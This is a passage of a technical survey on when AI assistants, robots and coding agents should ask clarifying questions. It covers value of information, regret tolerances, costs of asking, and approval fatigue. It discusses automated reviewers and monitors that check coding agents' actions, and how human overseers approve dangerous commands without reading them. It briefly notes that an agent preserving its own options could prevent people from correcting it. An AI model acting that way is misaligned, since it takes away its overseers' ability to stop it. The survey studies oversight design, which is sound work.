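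Javdani and colleagues first tried their method on film recommendations. They used ratings from 943 people to place 1,682 films in a space where similar films are close together, and divided the space into overlapping regions. In each trial they secretly picked a target film. The learner repeatedly offered two films, and a simulated user chose whichever was closer to the target. The learner could stop once a single region contained every film that fitted the answers. The table gives the average number of comparisons each method needed. All the methods used the same stopping rule, so they differed only in how they chose questions.

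| Method of choosing questions | 8 regions, each film in 2 | 12 regions, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| EC², with each film assigned to one of its regions at random | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Halving | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Best one-step improvement | 10.3 | 8.8 |

Identifying one film among 1,682 would take nearly 11 comparisons on average, even if every comparison split the remaining films exactly in half. In the second setting, halving needed only 7.4 comparisons, so most of the saving comes from stopping early. Choosing better questions saved about two more.

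In the second experiment, a simulated robot had to push the button on a microwave without knowing exactly where the microwave was. The robot had 2,000 hypotheses about the location, 50 possible pushes and 150 exploratory movements, in which it moved its hand along a path until it touched something. Over 1,000 trials, hyperedge cutting clearly beat halving and EC². But the one-step criterion did just as well, probably because two or three movements were usually enough and there was little to plan. Some locations belonged to six regions, so k was 7. If the locations were equally likely, the theory guaranteed only that the robot would need at most about 54 times the optimal number of movements.

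The method has two serious limitations. Its running time can grow exponentially with k, and on the film data it rose from 0.07 seconds at k = 3 to up to two minutes at k = 5. Like any method based on exact consistency, it also assumes that answers are never wrong. The simulated answers in both experiments met this assumption, but real people comparing films would sometimes answer wrongly.

### Learning a reward only as far as it changes behaviour

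In much work on learning what people want, the hypotheses are *reward functions*, formulas that score a system's behaviour. A simple one multiplies each feature of a robot's path, such as its distance from a laptop, by a weight and adds up the results. The robot learns the weights by showing a person two paths and asking which is better. The standard method chooses the two paths whose comparison should give the most information about the weights.

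In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that the standard method wastes questions because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. A weight may matter only for a few unusual paths, but the method gives it the same priority as any other. Doubling all the weights also leaves the best path unchanged, but it doubles every regret, so a tolerance of 2 is meaningless until the designers put all the reward functions on a common scale.

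Ellis and colleagues ask the designer to supply a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave. Their method then picks the question whose answer should, on average, leave the remaining reward functions most alike by that measure. Once the remaining functions all behave alike, further questions are pointless, even if the weights are still uncertain. The standard method is a special case in which the measure depends only on how probable the weights are.

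They ran three tests in which the robot or program learned in one setting and used the reward function in another:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of the features were distributed differently in the second setting.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and a different model of arm then had to use what it had learned.
- A program learned a scoring rule for writing from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary advice, and then applied it to a forum about philosophy.

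Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over the standard method in learning rewards that carry over to a new setting. The answers came from simulated people and agreed with the true reward function about 95% of the time. Part of the advantage comes from the change of setting, since the standard method doesn't account for where the robot will use what it learns.

Their notion of similar behaviour is stricter than the action-agreement rule requires. Two reward functions that have the same best path but rank the poor ones differently may still count as different, so the method can keep asking questions after the choice is settled. An earlier method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith comes closer to the rule. It finds two plausible reward functions for which the best path under one scores poorly under the other, and shows the person both paths. However, the system must be able to compute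 the best path for any reward function, which is often impractical.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the tolerance for regret to choose questions. Their learner seeks a plan whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It watches an expert who usually acts well, and it can choose the situation for the next demonstration. It labels each of its planned actions as correct, approximately correct or incorrect compared with each alternative, depending on the regret, then requests the demonstration that should reveal most about these labels.

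One of Bajgar and colleagues' examples shows how this test avoids wasted demonstrations. In one situation, the first of two actions is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, so the first is better either way. In another, each action is worth either 2 or 3, so it is unclear which is better. A demonstration can improve the learner's choice only in the second situation, but an older method can select the first because it responds to uncertainty about how reliably the expert will pick the better action. Another older method requested demonstrations where the expert's next action was hard to predict. In a simulated grid with a "jail" square where every action had the same result, it requested demonstrations from the jail forever. Bajgar and colleagues' method learned the best plan within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

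The other results are more mixed. On a random 10 × 10 grid with only two starting squares, a version of the method that gave more weight to frequently visited squares reached zero regret within 50 demonstrations, well ahead of the other methods. The unweighted version did about as well as learning the rewards. On an 8 × 8 grid where the learner could start anywhere, learning the rewards and learning about regret worked equally well. Choosing questions to inform the decision seems to help most when much of what the learner doesn't know is irrelevant to that decision.

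They also prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations, but it is far too large to be a practical guide. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, ε and δ of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9, the limit is more than a trillion.

The goal also differs from the action-agreement rule in allowing the plan to fail with probability δ, however bad the failure is. Suppose the assistant at the dining table thinks there is a 5% chance that the owner is sentimental. With δ at 0.1, it could bin the flower even at ε = 0, because binning is the best action with 95% probability and the size of the possible loss, 198, doesn't matter.

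Newer work doesn't always limit learning to what affects behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) returns to the robot with the coffee cup and aims the robot's questions at features its teacher neglected during the demonstrations. The method treats the weights of those features as unknown and tells the person which features to attend to. In simulation, it beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the robot still chooses the question most informative about the weights, so it may ask about the distance to a person even if every plausible weight would lead to the same path.

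Theorists have begun to study the same issue for language models, since a prompt usually has many good responses and a model needs to give only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) associates each candidate reward function with a set of optimal answers. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) consider a learner that receives several responses from an existing model and has to pick one that the true reward function accepts. They prove that this can be learned from examples exactly when a quantity called the *alignment dimension* is finite. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest collection of response pairs in which, for every way of choosing a winner from each pair, some candidate reward function accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers.

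Suppose all the candidate reward functions rank responses in the same order and differ only in how good a response must be to pass. Then no two of them can favour opposite members of a pair, so the dimension is zero, and the learner can pick the top-ranked response even if it never finds out exactly which responses pass. Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee assumes realizability and covers only new prompts from the same source as the training examples.

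### Acting on a set of probabilities

Decision theorists have a longer tradition of choosing under several hypotheses at once. Someone may know that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70% but have no reason to pick any particular number in that range. Their beliefs are then represented by a set of probabilities, or *credal set*, a term that *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi. If they picked one probability anyway and maximized expected value, their decision might depend on that arbitrary choice.

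Two well-known criteria avoid this. Levi's criterion, *E-admissibility*, keeps an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. *Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley championed, keeps an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that Aumann had considered maximality as early as 1962, and that it yields a partial ranking of the options, whereas Levi's criterion only selects a set of options. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms that characterize each criterion.

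Every E-admissible option is also maximal (*Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, 2018), but a maximal option may not be E-admissible. Troffaes (2018) shows the difference with six bets on the coin in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. The table adds each bet's largest regret, with every probability from 28% to 70% treated as a separate hypothesis.

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | E-admissible | Maximal | Largest regret |
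|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | No | No | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | No | Yes | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | No | No | 1.95 |

Bet 5 is a compromise that is never far from the best bet, but it isn't the best at any probability, so it isn't E-admissible. At a tolerance of 0.55, it is the only bet that is acceptable throughout the range, so a system using the action-agreement rule would choose it without asking what the probability is. A system that first discarded every option that wasn't E-admissible would lose Bet 5 and have to ask.

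Troffaes has a good argument against bet 5, though. Choosing bet 2 with 20% probability and bet 3 with 80% probability gives an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than bet 5's 2.35. This mixture has a largest regret of only 0.48. It is a sensible policy for someone who bets many times, but less attractive for a single high-stakes decision, because there is a 20% chance of ending up with bet 2, which can have a regret of 1.6.

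The more basic difference is that E-admissibility requires an option to be best under at least one hypothesis, while the action-agreement rule requires it to be nearly best under all of them. As new information rules out hypotheses, fewer options remain E-admissible, but more become acceptable under every remaining hypothesis. If only one option is E-admissible, it is the best under every probability in the set, and an assistant can take it without asking. If there are several, Levi's criterion permits any of them. Binning and keeping the pressed flower are both E-admissible, so an assistant using only this criterion could throw the flower away.

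## Weighing the stakes against the cost of a question

The action-agreement test ignores how probable each hypothesis is, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand can stop the assistant from acting just as easily as one with a probability of one half. The test's tolerance has also been an arbitrary number so far. Decision theory addresses both problems by comparing the value of an answer with the cost of the question.

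### What an answer is worth

The method dates from work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI assistants that can either act at once or ask their user something first. Let p(h) be the probability the system gives to hypothesis h, and U(a, h), as before, the value of action a if h is true. If the system acts now, the best it can expect is

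V(now) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ p(h) U(a, h)

where Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. An answer changes the probabilities, and the system can then choose again. Let V(y) be the best it can expect after hearing answer y. The system doesn't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it averages V(y) over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. The value of information is the difference between this average and V(now). If the question costs c, the system should ask only if the answer is worth more than c.

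Suppose the assistant at the dining table thinks the owner is indifferent with probability 0.6, thrifty with probability 0.3 and sentimental with probability 0.1. Keeping the pressed flower adds clutter, a loss of 2 for any owner. Binning it loses 200 if the owner is sentimental and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is 20. Without asking, the assistant should therefore keep the flower. With a perfectly reliable answer, it would keep the flower only for a sentimental owner, and its expected loss would fall from 2 to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The answer saves 1.8, so the assistant should ask only if the loss from asking is smaller than that.

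The answer is worth little, even with 200 at stake, because the assistant can limit its loss to 2 by keeping the flower. Whatever the three probabilities are, no answer can save it more than that. If keeping the flower meant a loss of 50 instead, the assistant would do better on average to bin it, and the same answer would be worth 15.

### Agreement and the price of asking

If one action is best under every hypothesis, an answer is worth nothing. The proof is short:

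1. Call the action a*. No other action does better under any hypothesis, so a* has the highest expected value whatever the probabilities are.
2. The system would therefore choose a* now, and it would still choose a* after any answer.
3. If we average the updated probabilities over all the possible answers, we get back the original ones. The expected value of a* after an answer is therefore, on average, the same as its expected value now, and the difference is zero.

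The converse also holds when answers are free and perfectly reliable. Such an answer is worth the expected regret of the action the system would otherwise take. Keeping the flower has a regret of 2 with probability 0.9, which again gives 1.8. If the expected regret is zero, the action has no regret under any hypothesis with nonzero probability, so it is best under all of them.

The converse, that an assistant should ask whenever plausible hypotheses disagree about what to do, fails once questions have a cost. Take the old theatre ticket, worth 5 to a sentimental owner and nothing to the others. Binning it loses 0.5 on average, keeping it loses 2, and a perfect answer would reduce the loss to 0.2. The hypotheses disagree, but the answer is worth only 0.3. If a question costs 0.5, the assistant should bin the ticket without asking and accept a one in ten chance of leaving the owner 3 worse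 off than if it had kept the ticket.

The same reasoning suggests setting the tolerance ε equal to the cost of a question. An action that passes the action-agreement test at tolerance ε has an expected regret of at most ε, so no answer can be worth more than ε. With this setting, the system will never skip a question worth asking, but it may still ask some that are not, as it would about the ticket.

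### Three criteria and an improbable catastrophe

Expected value is one way to weigh the stakes. Another is worst-case regret, the basis of the action-agreement test, which ignores how probable each hypothesis is. A third is to ask only if the action the system would otherwise take would cause severe harm under at least one hypothesis. These criteria often give the same result, though they differ when a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely.

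Suppose the assistant finds a jug of clear liquid. It is almost certainly water, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is a solvent that would ruin the drains if poured out, a loss of 5,000. Leaving the jug alone carries a loss of 2, and asking a question carries a loss of 1. The tolerance for regret is also 1, and "severe" means a loss of 100 or more.

- **Expected value:** Pouring the liquid away loses 0.5 on average and leaving it loses 2. A perfect answer is worth about 0.5, which is less than the question costs, so the assistant pours without asking.
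- **Worst-case regret:** Pouring could turn out 4,998 worse than leaving the jug, and leaving it could turn out 2 worse than pouring. Neither is within the tolerance, so the assistant asks. At a tolerance of 2, it would leave the jug without asking.
- **Severe harm:** The assistant would otherwise pour, because that is better on average. Pouring would do severe harm if the liquid were solvent, so the assistant asks.

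The next table applies the same settings to all three objects.

| Object | Expected value | Worst-case regret | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed flower | Ask | Ask | Keep without asking |
| Theatre ticket | Bin without asking | Ask | Bin without asking |
| Jug of clear liquid | Pour without asking | Ask | Ask |

The expected-value criterion depends on accurate probabilities. If the chance of solvent is really 1 in 1,000, pouring loses 5 on average and leaving the jug becomes the better choice. A perfect answer is then worth about 2, so the assistant should ask. But a system that has cleared a few hundred tables can't tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, so the probability it uses here is more or less a guess.

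The other two criteria work without the exact probability, but only if the solvent hypothesis is in the set. Cohen and Hutter's method, which keeps the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds β, would drop it at a β of 0.9, because the water hypothesis alone exceeds that threshold. Both criteria would then let the assistant pour without asking. A much looser cutoff would keep the solvent hypothesis, but it would also keep every other suspicion of similar probability, and the assistant might end up asking about most of what it touches. The severe-harm criterion also never prompts a question about a theatre ticket, so an assistant that clears the table every evening could repeatedly cause a sentimental owner a loss of 3.

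Using expected value can also lead to constant questions if the designers set a high enough penalty for disaster. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied a system that decides which of a coding agent's actions a person should review. He set a penalty of 1 for sending a safe action to the reviewer and 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked. If every action is one or the other, asking has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%. On 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything. This result depends heavily on the penalty of 50, which Turan acknowledges he chose himself.

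Developers of coding agents have adopted something close to the severe-harm criterion. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI's agent Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area where they can do little damage. A second model reviews any action that would reach outside the sandbox and tries to stop those that could do serious or irreversible harm. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three led to a question. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar reviewer, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.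 These reviewers judge the risk of an action directly and don't compare hypotheses about what the user wants.

### Questions that are informative but irrelevant

Many systems choose questions by how much the answers should reduce their uncertainty. The usual measure is *information gain*, expressed in bits. A yes-or-no question yields one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely. Information gain doesn't depend on what the system will do with the answer.

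The assistant could ask whether the owner is indifferent to odds and ends. It expects a "yes" with probability 0.6, so this question yields 0.97 bits. Asking whether the owner is sentimental yields only 0.47 bits, because the answer is probably "no". The first question therefore has the higher information gain, but it is worth only 1.2 for deciding about the flower, while the second is worth 1.8. If the owner says they are not indifferent, there is still a one in four chance that they are sentimental, so the assistant has to keep the flower even for a thrifty owner who wouldn't want it.

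Less relevant questions can have even higher information gain. If the assistant thinks the owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, asking which yields a full bit, and an assistant that chose questions only by information gain would ask that first. Once only the foreign coin is left on the table, no answer could change what the assistant does, but information gain would still favour asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object to information gain on these grounds in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, and add that it ignores how much different questions burden the user.

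Disagreement between programs can be just as poor a guide. ClarifyGPT, a system for writing code, has a language model write several programs for the same request and asks the user about differences in how they behave. According to *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a more selective method, ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. We should expect this from any form of the prediction-agreement rule, since programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

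Information gain does have advantages over cruder measures. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) examines a popular method in which a robot chooses the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. Suppose the robot needs to know how fast to move and considers any speed up to 10 metres per second. It may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which divides the range in half but is almost impossible to answer. The paper also proves that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this method. Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the uncertainty people would have about their own answers, which makes the questions easier to answer but doesn't make them relevant.

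Questions chosen for the information they give the robot can also mislead the person who answers them. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. To find out, it shows one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The person reasonably concludes that the robot still hasn't learned where the dishes go. In their tests, such questions gave people no more insight into what the robot had learned than random questions did.

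Information gain is a reasonable substitute for the value of an answer when a system doesn't know what decisions it will face, and so can't work out that value. The owner's taste in drinks, for example, may matter tomorrow morning. Information gain is a poor substitute when the system knows what it has to decide.

### Stakes with no common unit

All these calculations put the three possible owners' losses on one scale. This is easy to justify if the hypotheses are about facts, since a guest who gets ill suffers much the same harm whether the cause was nuts or milk. It is much harder to justify if the hypotheses are about what someone values, because each hypothesis has its own measure of value and the person's choices don't determine how to convert between these measures.

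Suppose we divide all the sentimental owner's values by 100, so that the flower is worth 2 and clutter is worth -0.02. The flower still matters 100 times as much as the clutter, so the owner would make all the same choices. But the assistant's calculations would give very different results.

| | Original units | Sentimental owner's values divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from keeping the flower | 2 | 1.80 |
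| Expected loss from binning it | 20 | 0.20 |
| Largest regret from keeping it | 2 | 2 |
| Largest regret from binning it | 198 | 1.98 |
| Value of a perfect answer | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Is one action best for every owner? | No | No |

After the change, throwing the flower away has both the lower expected loss and the lower worst-case regret. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, an assistant that maximizes expected value will throw the flower away without asking. Regrets scale with the units used for each hypothesis's values, so whoever picks the units decides how much each hypothesis counts. Adding a constant to all of a hypothesis's values doesn't change its regrets.

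Only the last row is unaffected by this. The exact same-action test, with a tolerance of zero, uses only each owner's ranking of the actions, which doesn't depend on the choice of units, so the assistant asks about the flower in both cases. However, the test prompts a question whenever the best action differs, whether the difference concerns the flower, the theatre ticket or something that matters even less. If the designers add a tolerance to avoid trivial questions, they need a common scale again.

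Philosophers have the same difficulty with rival ethical theories, which may rank the same options but give no way to convert one theory's units into another's. Engineers tend to settle the matter by convention. Habibian and colleagues scale each person's list of weights so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This makes the hypotheses numerically comparable, but it treats a person who hardly cares about anything the robot does as if they cared as much as everyone else. The result also depends on the robot's units of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres divides the weight on height by 100, and rescaling the list then changes all the other weights. Dong and colleagues set the stakes by hand, with 1 for correctly guessing an animal in a game and 10 for correctly diagnosing a disease. This ratio is an assumption, and a patient might want a much larger one.

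The assistant could also measure losses in units of interruption. Each hypothesis about the owner could include how much they would mind a question, and the assistant could divide every loss under that hypothesis by that amount, so that the arbitrary units cancel out. But this assumes that an interruption is equally bad for every possible owner, which is doubtful if one is busier or less patient than the others. The severe-harm criterion avoids the problem more simply if the designers list particular harms, such as deleted files or leaked passwords, instead of setting a numerical threshold.

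### What a question costs

The other side of the comparison is the cost of asking, which includes more than the few seconds it takes to reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the effort of reading a question separately from that of writing an answer, and they let users set both. Delay can cost more than either, particularly when the person is away and an agent can't continue without them. Trębacz and colleagues note that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page. (Some questions can wait without holding anything up.)

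Asking is also less worthwhile if the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose a sentimental owner would notice the flower in the bin and take it out again, losing 5 through annoyance. Binning now loses only 0.5 on average and a perfect answer is worth 0.3, so asking is no longer worthwhile if the question itself loses 0.5. Much of what agents do may be just as easy to correct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models, and only 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the wider situation.

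Coding agents seem to ask questions fairly rarely. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in about 3% of its turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and they objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of their prompts. In Anthropic's own data, however, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The two sets of users differ, and neither source shows how many of the questions were needed. The high rate of corrections suggests that the agent asks too little, although correcting some mistakes may take less effort than answering a question beforehand.

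### Overseers who approve without reading

Many agents add to the burden of clarifying questions by also asking permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they aren't reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

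In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a reviewer who stops 5% of dangerous commands provides at most a twentieth of the protection of a perfect one, so the expected harm would have to be at least 20 times as large to justify the same interruption.

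A question can be worthless even when its answers are usually right. Suppose the assistant asks whether to keep the flower, and the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The answer is then worth about 0.7 instead of 1.8. If the owner is wrong 10% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the assistant should keep the flower whatever the owner says. Even after a "no", there is a 1.2% chance that the owner is sentimental, so binning the flower has an expected loss of 2.4, compared with 2 for keeping it.

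Part of the problem is the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the approval prompts didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that few people paid attention even to the permission screens that appear when they install an app. With agents, it adds, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A system therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence of what its overseer wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,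 suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

If each question makes the next answer less reliable, the downside of asking includes the harm to later answers. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, that fell to 42%. Asking less was safer, but that follows almost directly from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan didn't fit to real people.

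Cutting the number of questions may not be enough to make people attentive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group let through about 60%, mostly by approving the actions when asked. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation with so few prompts. Some people may not have minded the extra actions, or may not have realized that they went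 beyond the request.

The content of the question probably matters as well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Yet 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changes critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions are ambiguous. Anthropic's figures also suggest that people take some questions more seriously than others. Users reject only 3% of requests to run a particular command, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also show people what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easier to judge than a line of code.

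## Disagreements that matter only later in a plan

So far the assistant has made one decision at a time, and each ended with the item in the bin or back on the table. Most tasks take many steps, and an early step can rule out later ones. A system that checks only whether its hypotheses disagree about the next step can therefore fail to ask a question it needed to. If it instead checks whether they disagree about a complete plan fixed in advance, it can ask about something it would soon have found out anyway.

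### Two ways to get the timing wrong

Suppose the owner has just unpacked a new blender and left the box on the table. Recycling the box is worth 2, and storing it in a cupboard is worth 1 because it takes up space. The owner may keep the blender or return it, but recycling gives the better immediate result either way, so a one-step test lets the assistant recycle the box without asking. However, the shop gives refunds only for goods in their original boxes, and the refund is worth 60.

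| First step | Total if the owner keeps the blender | Total if the owner returns it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle the box | 2 | 2 | 59 |
| Store the box | 1 | 61 | 1 |

Over the whole plan, recycling can be 59 worse than storing, while storing is never more than 1 worse than recycling. With a tolerance of 1, the assistant should store the box. It still has no reason to ask, since the owner hasn't tried the blender yet and couldn't give a useful answer.

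Now suppose the assistant is cooking for a dinner party at eight o'clock. Eating in the garden loses 30 if it rains, and eating indoors loses 10 if it doesn't. At three in the afternoon, neither "cook, then serve in the garden" nor "cook, then serve indoors" is acceptable in both kinds of weather, so a test that compares these two plans makes the assistant interrupt the owner. But both plans begin with the same cooking, so the assistant can start now, look out of the window at eight and serve the food in the right place, with no regret whether or not it rains.

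### Comparing whole plans

A plan therefore has to include choices that depend on what the system finds out along the way. Researchers call such a plan a *policy*. To test a possible first step a, let B(h) be the most the system could achieve from now on if it knew that hypothesis h was true. Let B(a, h) be the most it could achieve if it took step a first and only then learned that h was true. The regret of the step under h is

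B(h) − B(a, h)

and the step passes if this is at most ε for every data-consistent h.

A step that passes leaves a good continuation open under every hypothesis, but the system may still fail to find the right continuation. Storing the box doesn't help if the assistant doesn't learn before the shop's deadline that the owner wants a refund. The system therefore needs a later chance to tell the hypotheses apart by looking or asking, and it should count the burden of doing so against the plan. If no first step passes, or if this is the last chance to find out which hypothesis is true, the system should try to find out now.

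A tolerance applied to each step separately can allow a large loss over a long task. Under any one hypothesis, the regret of the whole plan is the sum of the regrets of its steps, because each step's regret measures how much that step gave up of what was still achievable. Twenty steps that each pass at a tolerance of 1 can therefore lose 20 in total. To prevent this, the designers can set a single tolerance for the whole task and have the system keep a running total of regret under each hypothesis.

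Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse a closely related problem, in which an agent starts work without knowing its true goal and a person reveals it later. They prove that the best policy before then balances the agent's expected reward, averaged over the possible goals, against its average ability to achieve those goals once it learns the true one. If the agent has the same probability p of learning the goal at every step, the two get weights of 1 − p and p. An agent that expects to wait almost forever does best to maximize its average reward over the possible goals. One of their examples is an Uber driver without a passenger, who may do best to wait near many likely customers.

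This approach averages over the goals, so it can still sacrifice an unlikely one. It would recycle the blender box if the chance of a return were below 1 in 60, whereas the whole-plan test would store the box as long as a return remained among the hypotheses.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent on its way to a goal can push a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. They compared an agent that took the best route with a cautious one that was also penalized for changing its ability to achieve 20 randomly generated goals. Neither agent knew its true goal until halfway through the 20 steps. Over 1,000 random true goals, the cautious agent did better 78% of the time. In a second world, where the danger was bumping into a person walking back and forth, it did better only 49% of the time, and they are unsure why the results differ.

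They also warn that an agent that preserves its own options may prevent people from correcting it. The agent should instead preserve the options its overseer might want, including the option to stop it.

### Putting off questions until they matter

In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But all three pies need the same crust, so the robot makes it, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

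Some designs can't produce this plan because one module works out what the person wants, and only then does another act on the result. Shah and his co-authors prefer what they call *assistance*, where a single system does both and treats asking a question as an action it can schedule. This also lets the system skip irrelevant questions. Shah imagines a household robot that asks what time you like dinner, what colour you would paint your house, and where you would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer would reveal something about your preferences, but an assistive robot would save the last question until an alien landing seemed likely.

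Shah says the paper is about ideal agents and doesn't cover how to build one. The pie is also a convenient example, because other uncertainties about what Alice wants would affect the pastry. If she might want a lid on the apple pie, the robot should make enough dough for one. If she might prefer a cheesecake, it has to ask before making any pastry.

A robot can work out in advance which questions could ever matter. The robot that Zhang and colleagues sent to turn off a switch asks only about features that the best route would change under some combination of permissions. They call these best routes *dominating policies*. The robot knows the layout of the building and treats anything it hasn't received permission to change as forbidden. The method for finding the routes goes as follows:

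1. Assume that the user permits everything. The quickest route crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of relevant features.
2. Forbid the carpet. The best remaining route moves the first box and opens a door, so both go on the list.
3. Forbid the carpet and the first box. The robot would now move the second box and open the same door, so the second box joins the list.
4. Forbid the carpet and both boxes. The robot would walk around the boxes and open the door, which adds nothing new.

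The search ends once it has covered every combination of the features on the list. Four features have 16 combinations, but the method can skip 11 that earlier results already cover. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature still doubles the work, but a feature adds no work if no dominating policy changes it.

The list also shows which questions depend on others. Both routes that move a box go through the same door, so asking about the boxes is useful only if the user allows the robot to open that door. If the user forbids the carpet but allows the door, the robot already has a safe route, and asking about the boxes could only make the trip quicker.

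Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot can ask only once, about a fixed number of features, before it moves. It chooses the features that minimize its worst-case regret compared with any other question. In 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets, this method's advantage over a greedy shortcut was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When it could ask about nearly everything, even random questions did well. A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that has no route it knows to be safe. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe route or proving that none exists.

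### How long a question can wait

The robot with the switch asks before it sets off, while the robot with the pie waits until the crust is ready. The pie robot can safely wait only because nothing it does in the meantime depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* how quickly an answer loses value when the earlier steps do depend on it.

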